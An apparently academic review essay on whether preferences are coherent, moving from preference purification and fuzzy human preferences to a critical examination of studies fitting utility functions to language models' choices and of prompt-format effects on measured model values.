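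The woman might reflect and decide that the mug is worth about $4 to her, and that she refused to sell it for $5 only because she was reluctant to part with it. In that case she prefers the $5, and her refusal was a mistake. Or she might find that nothing she cares about settles the matter, in which case she has no preference and neither answer was a mistake. Her choices alone don't tell us which of these is true.

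The account also leaves open when a preference begins to exist. If people must actually have done the thinking, most have no preferences about mugs until someone asks, though they may construct a real one by answering. If it is enough that Jill would reach a certain ranking on reflection, she can have the preference already, but only if reflection leads to the same ranking whichever format she starts from.

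### A disposition to choose

Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that preferences are dispositions that depend on people's beliefs and can have different underlying causes. Fragility, for example, is a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and glass and china can be fragile for different physical reasons.

A disposition can have exceptions. A fragile glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Similarly, someone disposed to choose a mug over $5 might take the money because she wrongly believes the mug is cracked. She still has the disposition if she would normally choose the mug and something explains the exceptions.

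Neither of the woman's answers is clearly the exception, because people often both choose and sell things. She seems to have one disposition to keep a mug she owns and another to take money over a mug she doesn't own. Both may be stable and may cause her answers, but neither is a preference that holds across formats. To call one answer an error, we would need an independent reason to think that one format interferes with what she is disposed to do.

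### Removing the mistakes

Economists who want to judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences need a way to identify those preferences, even while philosophers disagree about what a preference is. When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat the departures from rational choice as mistakes, try to remove their effects, and take what remains to be the true preference. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this preference purification.

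Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Han Bleichrodt and his co-authors offer a statistical method. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She fits a model that lets the patient give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities, then sets both parameters to the values required by expected utility theory. That theory ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

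The same idea applies to the mug. If students feel the loss of a mug 2.28 times as strongly as the gain of one, a mug worth $3.12 to choosers will be worth $7.12 to sellers. Resetting the weight on losses to 1 makes it worth $3.12 to both. But an economist who thought that people don't appreciate a mug until they own it could just as easily correct the $3.12 up to $7.12. Infante and colleagues point out that even if it is irrational for the two values to differ, that doesn't show which is wrong.

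They accept that purification is sometimes reasonable. Households often fail to choose the cheapest energy tariff even when every supplier sells the same product. It is safe to assume these households would prefer to pay less and have made a mistake. Tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but there is no similar way to rank a mug against $5.

### The inner rational agent

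Infante and colleagues' main objection starts from what purification must achieve. In one of Sunstein and Thaler's examples, cafeteria customers tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently, so the manager can't rely on their choices to decide what to display. Their purified preferences can guide her only if, unlike their choices, they don't depend on the display.

The next premise is that these preferences belong to the customers. Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", not as judged by an expert. The consistency of the preferences therefore has to come from the customers' own reasoning, not from an outside ranking such as energy tariffs ordered by price.

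Purification assumes that each customer is capable of reasoning that, if free of errors, would rank all the relevant options the same way in every context. Infante and colleagues call the imagined source of this reasoning an inner rational agent. In this picture, a person's ordinary psychology is a shell around the agent, and the shell distorts what the agent wants.

They then argue that psychology gives no grounds for believing in such an agent. Behavioural economists use psychology to explain departures from rational choice, but rational choice needs a psychological explanation too. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, but this doesn't supply that explanation. System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so we have no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences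 by itself.

Finally, Infante and colleagues argue that even perfect reasoning might not remove the effect of context. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if his reasons don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can follow the inclination he shares with Joe, to take whatever is in front, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

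If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. That wouldn't reveal a preference Joe already had.

The economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices, one between gambles 1 and 2 and the other between gambles 3 and 4. Savage's answers were inconsistent, and he had to resolve the inconsistency. He later described each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

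| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. This pair of preferences contradicts expected utility theory. Tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes in a pair, so on that theory they shouldn't affect his choice, and tickets 1–11 offer the same choice in both pairs. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he wouldn't, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

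He could also have become consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his reflections led to the only correct answer. They also doubt that people who choose gambles 1 and 4 have made the kind of mistake that Bleichrodt's method would correct. The method treats them as if they had the probabilities wrong, although the experimenter has just told them the probabilities.

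This critique shows that choices can depend on context without being mistaken. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the cake example assumes that SuperReasoner's reasons leave the choice open. Infante and colleagues would still let a doctor fit a consistent model to a patient's answers, provided she treats it as a useful simplification. They call this regularising the data. The doctor can then use a definite answer without claiming that the patient had it in mind.

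### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) questioned the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. According to Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), Hausman agreed that there are no inner rational agents but denied that purification needs them. His example was a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. Her concern for her health and her regret seem enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied that this argument also implicitly relies on an inner agent.

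Beck tries to settle the matter by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. People are procedurally rational if they reach their attitudes by reasoning correctly, and structurally rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they arrived at them. He defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if she were structurally rational but otherwise as similar as possible to how she actually is. This definition requires only a standard for comparing her actual attitudes with more coherent ones, not a hidden reasoner inside her.

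The woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Structural rationality then requires her to intend to choose the fruit. If she intends to choose the cake instead, she can become rational by changing that one intention.

But she could also become rational by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Beck admits that this too is a single change, and that several rational versions of a person may be equally close to her. He proposes using other evidence to break the tie, such as the fact that health tends to be good for people. This works for his purposes because he regards preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, not as what makes it good for her.

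The tiebreaker helps less in deciding what she prefers. If both versions are equally close to her, the health benefits may show that fruit is better for her, but not that she already preferred it. The mug example raises the same problem, because the woman could become consistent either by lowering her selling price or by valuing the mug more when she chooses.

Even when only one version is closest, Beck's account gives a standard for correcting answers, not a cause of them. The woman's purified preference for fruit needn't have played any part in what she said or did. Beck also notes that the correct answer can change. If she chooses cake again and this cements her preference for it, the closest rational version of her may then prefer cake.

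### Preferences with no precise answer

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have the precise, consistent preferences that expected utility theory requires, but argues that they may still have no precise preference for economists to discover. Someone may be obliged to settle on one ranking but not on any particular one, and Thoma calls such people fuzzy.

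Desires can be fuzzy because they are vague. Suppose a man cares only about having a tasteful flat. He looks at a long row of flats, each with very slightly better fixtures than the one before. He is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats because the difference is too small to make a tacky flat tasteful, but he clearly prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, he would have to prefer some flat to the one before it, and nothing in his taste determines which.

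People may also know what they want but not how to weigh one want against another. Suppose someone is comparing a small flat near the countryside with flats of various sizes in the city. They would choose the city for a large enough flat, but they may have no exact size in mind at which they would switch. This is different from being indifferent. If they were exactly indifferent between the country flat and a city flat of 60 square metres, they would prefer a city flat of 61 square metres to the country flat. Yet they may find the choice between the country flat and the 61-square-metre flat just as hard.

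Attitudes to risk can be fuzzy too. Someone who prefers gambles 1 and 4 could become consistent by taking less risk or by taking more. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact about which change would better reflect the person's attitude. She doesn't claim that all inconsistency comes from fuzziness, and some may come from ordinary mistakes.

People's desires might stay vague even after they make up their minds. The man could refine his taste until he has a precise idea of what counts as tasteful. He could also pick an arbitrary cut-off, so that he is no longer a money pump. In the second case, his choices become consistent, but his underlying desires are as vague as before.

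Economists who insist on a precise answer have to supply the missing precision themselves, and Thoma thinks their own values often influence the result. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and Bleichrodt's method favours a neutral attitude to risk. Beck's use of health as a tiebreaker may be sensible if the aim is to help people, but Thoma would say that it no longer measures only what those people want.

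She recommends considering a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which leaves some comparisons unresolved. It excludes choices that involve a clear mistake, such as a false belief, and accepts only the rankings that stay the same across contexts. In both formats, the woman with the mug would choose it over $2 and would choose $8 over it. But her choice between the mug and $5 depends on the format. She would be wrong to say she prefers $2 to the mug, but there may be no right answer about $5.

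Her answers would look the same if the mug were worth exactly $3 to her and the selling format pushed her price up. To support that explanation, a researcher would need evidence that the higher price was a mistake. The researcher could show the woman both answers, correct any false beliefs, and ask her to reconsider on several occasions. If she lowers her selling price every time, it becomes more plausible that the format distorted it. If she sometimes lowers that price and sometimes decides that she had undervalued the mug when choosing, her preference is probably fuzzy.

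## The claim that coherent utilities emerge in larger models

The woman with the mug gave answers in two formats, and no single ranking fitted both sets. Research on language models has mostly started with one format, a choice between two options. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that a single utility function accounts for most of a large model's choices but fits a smaller model's choices less well. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

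### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They tested five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. (The figure of 18 comes from the main text. An appendix lists 28.)

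They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" counted as indifferent. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test, so they started with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then chose more pairs in which the fitted utilities were close and the outcomes had rarely been compared. After several rounds, they had a Thurstone model with an average utility and a variance for every outcome.

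They then checked the fitted utilities against comparisons they had left out. A prediction was correct if the language model chose the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time.

### What changed with scale

The share of correct predictions rose steadily with a model's score on MMLU. Cycles also became rarer. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive, meaning their choice rates were further from 50% on average, even after the researchers combined the two orders.

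Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that the utilities were more than a summary of the models' A-or-B answers. Someone who maximises expected utility should give a 50% chance of $100 a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this, because it gives each gamble its own utility, but the gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models got larger. The gap also shrank with scale for prompts that left the probabilities out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

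Larger models also tended to favour events that lead to outcomes they favour. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, such as working hard and getting a promotion, and calculated what the earlier event should be worth given the later ones and their probabilities. The larger the model, the closer its utilities were to these figures. The match became much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

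The researchers also studied the models' activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict the utility of the outcome in the text. In larger models, utilities from the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

Finally, they asked questions that a model could answer in its own words, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time.

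### The case for calling them values

Mazeika and colleagues argue against the view that a language model repeats opinions from its training text, with nothing connecting one answer to the next. Unconnected opinions would be unlikely to form a single ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid strikes that also predicts new comparisons. The models also can't be relying on memory of their earlier answers, since each prompt was separate. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, the Center for AI Safety, where many of the researchers work, adds that the choices of larger models have properties associated with goal-directed decisions.

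The utilities of different models also become more alike as the models grow. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text causes this, and they accept that one could call it a bias in the training data. But they argue that a utility function has much more structure than a simple bias and lets a model maximise utility.

This reply seems reasonable. People also get many of their values from what others say and write, so a ranking learned from text could still be a value. But the case then depends on whether the ranking guides decisions and stays the same when researchers ask in another way.

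### Robustness checks within one format

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions from English into six other languages. They changed capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, reworded the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long extracts from software projects. Each time, the new utilities correlated strongly with the originals. When they changed the temperature, the correlations were above 0.99.

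When outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, two sets of utilities can correlate strongly and still rank many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If utilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.95 means that about one pair in ten is reversed, and most of the reversed pairs have similar utilities. A change of wording could therefore reverse many close comparisons, perhaps including those between lives in different countries, without lowering the correlation much.

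All these checks also keep the choice between two options, without testing prices, ratings or a neutral answer. A similar check on Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, such as repeating the choices in French, would not have revealed their preference reversals, which appeared only when the students were asked to price the bets.

The free-text questions are therefore the main test across formats, and the result is mixed. If a museum has ten well-known paintings, naming the top one 60% of the time is far better than chance, so the answers in the two formats are related. But even the largest models named something other than their supposed favourite almost 40% of the time, though some of these misses may be near-ties. The matches might not come from a value either, because the training text probably mentions the most famous painting most often, which could make it the most likely answer in both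 formats. Researchers could test this by comparing how well fame and fitted utility predict the free-text answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B so that its A-or-B choices resembled those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of its free-text answers that matched its top option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. If both formats draw on the same values, changing the choices should also change the free-text answers, and the small drop is consistent with that. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the model's top options changed in training.

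Other formats may give less coherent results. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numbers instead of choices, such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight or a hotel. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could reproduce them. This is a reason not to assume that a model that makes coherent choices will also give coherent prices. It isn't evidence about the models' own values, because they were judging someone else's preferences.

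### How much a good fit shows

A utility function can fit a fixed set of answers and still be little help in predicting others. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosophers' complaint that such representations "come cheap". They think the real test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. Mazeika and colleagues' held-out comparisons meet part of this objection. The pairs were new, but their outcomes had already appeared in other pairs, and each outcome had two adjustable numbers of its own. The fitted utilities alone could not predict choices about a 501st outcome, or about one of the 500 with a detail changed.

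High accuracy is also easier to reach than it sounds, because many comparisons are easy. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes in the same group. Five sixths of all pairs contain outcomes from different groups, and a utility function would predict those perfectly. It would get half of the rest right by chance, for a total of about 92%. A cycle could arise only among three outcomes from the same group. About 1 in 36 sets of three meet that condition, and a quarter of those would form cycles, so cycles would make up about 0.7% of all sets of three.

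This imaginary model has only a very coarse ranking. Treating its fitted utilities as exact would mean attributing to it about 20,000 preferences that it doesn't have.

Larger models are more decisive than this, which suggests that they aren't choosing at random within broad groups. But a decisive model could still change its answer with the wording, picking a kayak over a parrot 99% of the time under one wording and the parrot 99% of the time under another. Mazeika and colleagues say that decisive choices alone could be randomly arranged, so they also look at cycles and fit.

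### What the ranking is a ranking of

Even if a model has a fine-grained ranking behind its choices, that ranking may not reflect what the model values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare the populations of US cities. They estimated how many rankings each model's answers reflected, and for three of the seven the estimate was one or barely more. A consistent ranking of cities by population doesn't show that a model prefers New York to Denver.

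A model asked which outcome it prefers may likewise be predicting which one people, or a helpful assistant, would call better. People broadly agree that poverty and asteroid strikes are bad, so these predictions would be fairly coherent. The results on gambles fit this explanation too, because a model that understands probability better will better predict what a sensible person would say about a 50% chance of $100.

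The researchers' work on politics gives another reason for caution. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it was Joe Biden, Donald Trump or another political figure, and fitted utilities to its choices as before. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Trump at only 0.13. A sentence at the start of the prompt can therefore change which utility function the same model produces. The ordinary assistant's utilities might be stable as long as nobody gives it another role, but saying that its values depend on context is a weaker claim than saying that the model has one set of values.

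The probes show only that a researcher can read the utilities from the model's activations. A model that understands a sentence about an asteroid strike will probably have activations that reflect how bad the strike is, whether or not these affect its choices. A probe could also overfit, because there are thousands of activations and only 500 outcomes, so its accuracy would mean most on outcomes left out of its training.

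Changing the activations is a better test of whether they affect choices. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Berg and Kaiser added a positive or negative signal to a model's activations. Stronger signals shifted the model's later choices more. In the open model OLMo 2 32B, choices hardly depended on such signals after the first stage of training, and the dependence emerged during later training on preferred answers. So something like a sense of good and bad can influence what a model chooses, and the influence may depend on how developers train the model as well as on its size. Jhaveri and colleagues also note that such states are weaker and less consistent when nobody interferes with the activations.

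### Whether the ranking guides other behaviour

If fitted utilities are goals, a model might work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted each model's utilities, then asked it to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical failure reports for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

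Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, because texts won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. The promised outcome could matter too. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the text beat one written with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time.

A model with stable values could still behave this way, just as a journalist can prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both. But the result does count against the idea that a model pursues its fitted utilities whenever it can. The link between preferences and behavior may also depend on the task. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on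 how well they performed tasks.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a closer match between two formats. They let 20 models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to turn the results into questions that would prompt similar writing. When the models could choose between these questions and ones people had posted on Quora, they almost always chose the ones based on the free writing. What the models wrote freely therefore helped predict what they chose. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and the Quora questions may have been worse written.

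The match may not extend far beyond writing. Of the 400 free essays, 84% were contemplative, often on subjects such as memory or silence. When the researchers gave the same models free time with web search and a computer for running programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models may have stable interests that they express differently with different tools, but it would have been hard to predict from the essays alone how they used the computer.

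### Whether the trend holds in newer models

Other researchers soon adopted the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same fit to statements about education and uses the fit's accuracy to measure coherence. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Ren and colleagues extended the method from hypothetical outcomes to what they call experienced utility, with a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. It is less clear whether coherence still rises with scale, partly because researchers measure coherence differently.

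The broadest replication supports the trend. Wang and colleagues tested models from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required each one to carry out the task it chose. When models chose between questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67 with capability) and stronger preferences (0.51). They measured capability with a newer index because many of these models score close to the maximum on MMLU.

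Part of this trend may come from weaker models' habit of picking whichever option is in a certain position. Excluding models with a strong position habit, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for questions. For workplace tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause.

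That is a fair definition of coherence, but the cause matters for the claim that values emerge. A weak model that keeps picking "A" may have no ranking, or it may have one that the habit hides. If it has a hidden ranking, fewer cycles in stronger models would mean less noise and bias around values that were already there. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

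Zhou and Ackerman got good fits on newer models but saw little effect of size. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst of 28 fits reached 88.9%. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Perhaps coherence levels off once models are capable enough, and a small model from 2026 may be past that point. The outcomes may also have been easier to rank than the original 500, because each comparison was within one subject, such as lives saved in different countries.

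Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with size within one family of models. They made an outcome gradually better and checked whether a model chose it at least as often after each improvement. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. All three did better when they could reason before answering, and the smallest version with reasoning (58.2%) beat both larger ones without it. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as failure, and three models are too few to establish a trend. But it covers new cases, which a good fit to old answers does not.

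The effect of scale may also depend on the subject. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking was enough to describe how Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models, chose between people in moral dilemmas, while describing the choices of the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B took about two. For jokes, it took about three rankings to describe the larger model's choices and only one to describe the smaller model's.

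Jhaveri and colleagues still expect models to become more coherent. They cite both the original trend and Ajayi and colleagues' evidence of incoherence, but they also point out that developers now train for consistency directly. Some of this training teaches a model to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, and some gives it a steadier character. If this works, future models will pass more tests of coherence whatever their size. Researchers testing whether a value holds across formats would then need formats that the training didn't cover.

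## Prompt format effects compared with the values being measured

To judge a format effect, researchers need to compare it with the differences they are measuring, such as those between countries, models or options. A two-point shift on a 100-point scale is trivial if two models differ by 40 points, but not if they differ by one. Mazeika and colleagues found that rewording a two-option question barely changed a model's overall ranking of the options, but that doesn't show how large format effects are elsewhere or how much they matter.

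### Reversed scales and numbered answers

Khan and colleagues compared the effects of prompt format with the differences between countries. In a study reported in March 2025, they gave five leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four answer options. They listed the options in one order or the reverse, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text.

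When the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring options were a third of a point apart, and the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries was 0.114. Reversing the options or asking for a number instead of text often moved a model's answers by more than that. A model's average would shift by 0.114 if its answers moved one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

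The shifts may have been even larger than they look. The paper's formula multiplies the average in each condition by that condition's share of the answers before subtracting. With equal shares, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 would give an effect of 0.1, not 0.2. (The paper also describes the measure as the plain difference between the averages, which would be 0.2.)

However, 0.114 is a small difference to exceed, because answers within a country usually differ much more than national averages do. If half the people in one country choose the top option and half the bottom one, while another country splits 60–40, the two averages differ by only 0.1. The result therefore shows that a change of format can affect which country a model seems to resemble, but not that format matters more than differences between individuals' values.

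### Ratings of job applicants

Khan and colleagues also tested models on a hiring task that never mentioned values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The prompts differed in four ways. Models either compared the two letters or rated each separately, and the rating scale had four, five or six points. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and only some prompts asked for two or three sentences of reasons.

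The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk where the result was significant at the 1% level.

| Cultural dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Scale length | Role | Asking for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
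| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Asking for reasons produced the two largest effects. Power distance shifted little under any of the changes, and masculinity or femininity hardly shifted with scale length or role. A small shift could mean that the models had a stable preference, or that they had no preference between the two letters, leaving little for the format to distort.

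It seems odd that the effect of asking for reasons was not significant for uncertainty avoidance (0.298) but was highly significant for masculinity or femininity, where it was smaller (0.283). The formula may be responsible. If 80% of the ratings come from one condition and both conditions average 0.5, the formula gives an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 when there is none. It would be safest to ignore the effects without an asterisk and treat the size of the others as approximate.

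Khan and colleagues chose three roles that they thought should not lead to different views of a good letter. But the hiring manager in their prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour long-term thinking and a tolerance for uncertainty, the two dimensions on which role mattered most. A person with stable values might also rate the letters differently after reading that prompt.

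It's less clear why asking for reasons matters so much. Reasons a model writes before its rating become part of the text it works from, so they could bring new considerations into the rating, as stopping to think may do in people. But the answer template in the paper's appendix puts the rating above the reasons. If the models followed that order, the request alone must have changed their ratings.

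### Separating noise from wording

Khan and colleagues averaged three runs of each prompt, mostly at temperature 0, so they measured format effects but not how much answers vary from one run to the next. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both. They gave 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a "cultural map", on subjects such as happiness, religion and abortion. For each model and question, they repeated one prompt ten times and then tried 30 versions of the prompt, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. They compared the results with how much the models differed from each other:

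ratio = (spread over repetitions + spread over prompts) / spread between models.

Each spread is a standard deviation. If a model's answers vary by 0.3 over repetitions and 0.9 over prompts, while the models' averages vary by 1.5, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.8. When the ratio is above 1, one answer is weak evidence of how the model differs from the others.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers, with a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56. It varied a great deal between models. Qwen2.5 3B had no ratios above 1 and Yi 6B had nine out of ten. GPT-4o had six and its smaller sibling GPT-4o mini only two, although the researchers queried them in the same way. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one, but the setup gave it no variation over repetitions, so its ratios are minimum estimates.)

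Adding the two spreads overstates their combined size. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, so spreads of 0.6 and 0.6 combine to about 0.85, not 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad call their sum a conservative upper bound, but overstating the combined spread can push a pair's ratio above 1, so their count of 49 is probably too high. Adding the variances instead would lower a ratio by at most 29%, so the 14 pairs with ratios above 2 would still exceed 1.

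The ratio also depends on how much the models disagree. Suppose every model's answer is close to 8 on a ten-point scale, with averages that vary by only 0.1. Then 0.15 of noise gives a ratio of 1.5, although each model's answer is very steady. A high ratio shows that we can't use the question to tell the models apart, but each model may still have a stable answer.

A low ratio can also mislead. The median ratio was only 0.57 for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, partly because four of the models always gave the maximum score of 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 reworded prompts, though mostly by modest amounts, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests only whether a measurement is reliable. A model could pass on every question even if its answers had nothing to do with culture.

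Even so, with neutral prompts, all ten models that the researchers could place were in the half of the map that emphasises self-expression over survival. The evidence that models lean towards self-expression is much stronger than the evidence about which country a model is closest to.

### Which parts of a prompt matter

Personality tests allow a similar comparison when the researcher tells the model whom to imitate. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 small open models to answer test items as one of five people described in the prompt. They also used five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the description, the instructions, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Combined with the five people, these make 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per item. If a model's answers reflect the person it is playing,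 they should change with the person but not with the other four parts.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of each of the five possible answers. They measured the distance between two prompts as the probability that would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it would move along the answer scale. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, two versions of the prompt for the same person and item differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

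In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols changed answers more than rewording the description or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these four parts of the prompt together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of person did. The choice of person had close to zero influence in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but the four parts still explained more of the variation for some items in models with 14 billion parameters.

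This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets four sources of unwanted variation against one wanted source, the person described. If all five sources had equal influence, the unwanted ones would account for 80% of the explained variation. A share above 50% therefore doesn't mean that any single unwanted source, such as the option symbols, mattered more than the person. The result also depends on how different the five people are. A short description of someone who likes yoga, photography and late-night coding gives little indication of how talkative she is.

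Some of the rewordings aren't equivalent either. One description says that this woman sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, and a supposed paraphrase gives her "financial struggles" and "the heavy weight of economic pressure". This probably doesn't explain the results, because in most models the wording of the description had less influence than the instructions or symbols.

Schwager and colleagues also found that the smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some changes in the prompt. They interpret this as a failure to process the text, not as stability. A model that ignored the question would pass any test of whether its answers stay the same when the question is reworded, so a test of stability also has to check that answers change when the content does.

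Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on average. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wordings affecting some judges differently from others. A wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has little average effect, but it matters to anyone using only one of them. The study measured safety ratings rather than models' values, and its prompts all kept the same answer format.

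### Choices and dollar values

Experimenters found human preference reversals when they compared choices with prices. Ford and colleagues ran the closest test in language models, asking six models about the preferences of a described customer. Some prompts asked for the most she would pay for one item. Others gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. The sign of that change shows which offer she is supposed to prefer, although the answer isn't a plain choice.

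Suppose one hotel room costs $200 and another $260, and the model answers that she would pay up to $240 for the first and $320 for the second. The first room would then leave her $40 better off and the second $60 better off. The price of the second room could rise by $20 before the two offers were equal, so the model should answer +$20 to the direct question. If it answers −$15, its two kinds of answer favour different rooms.

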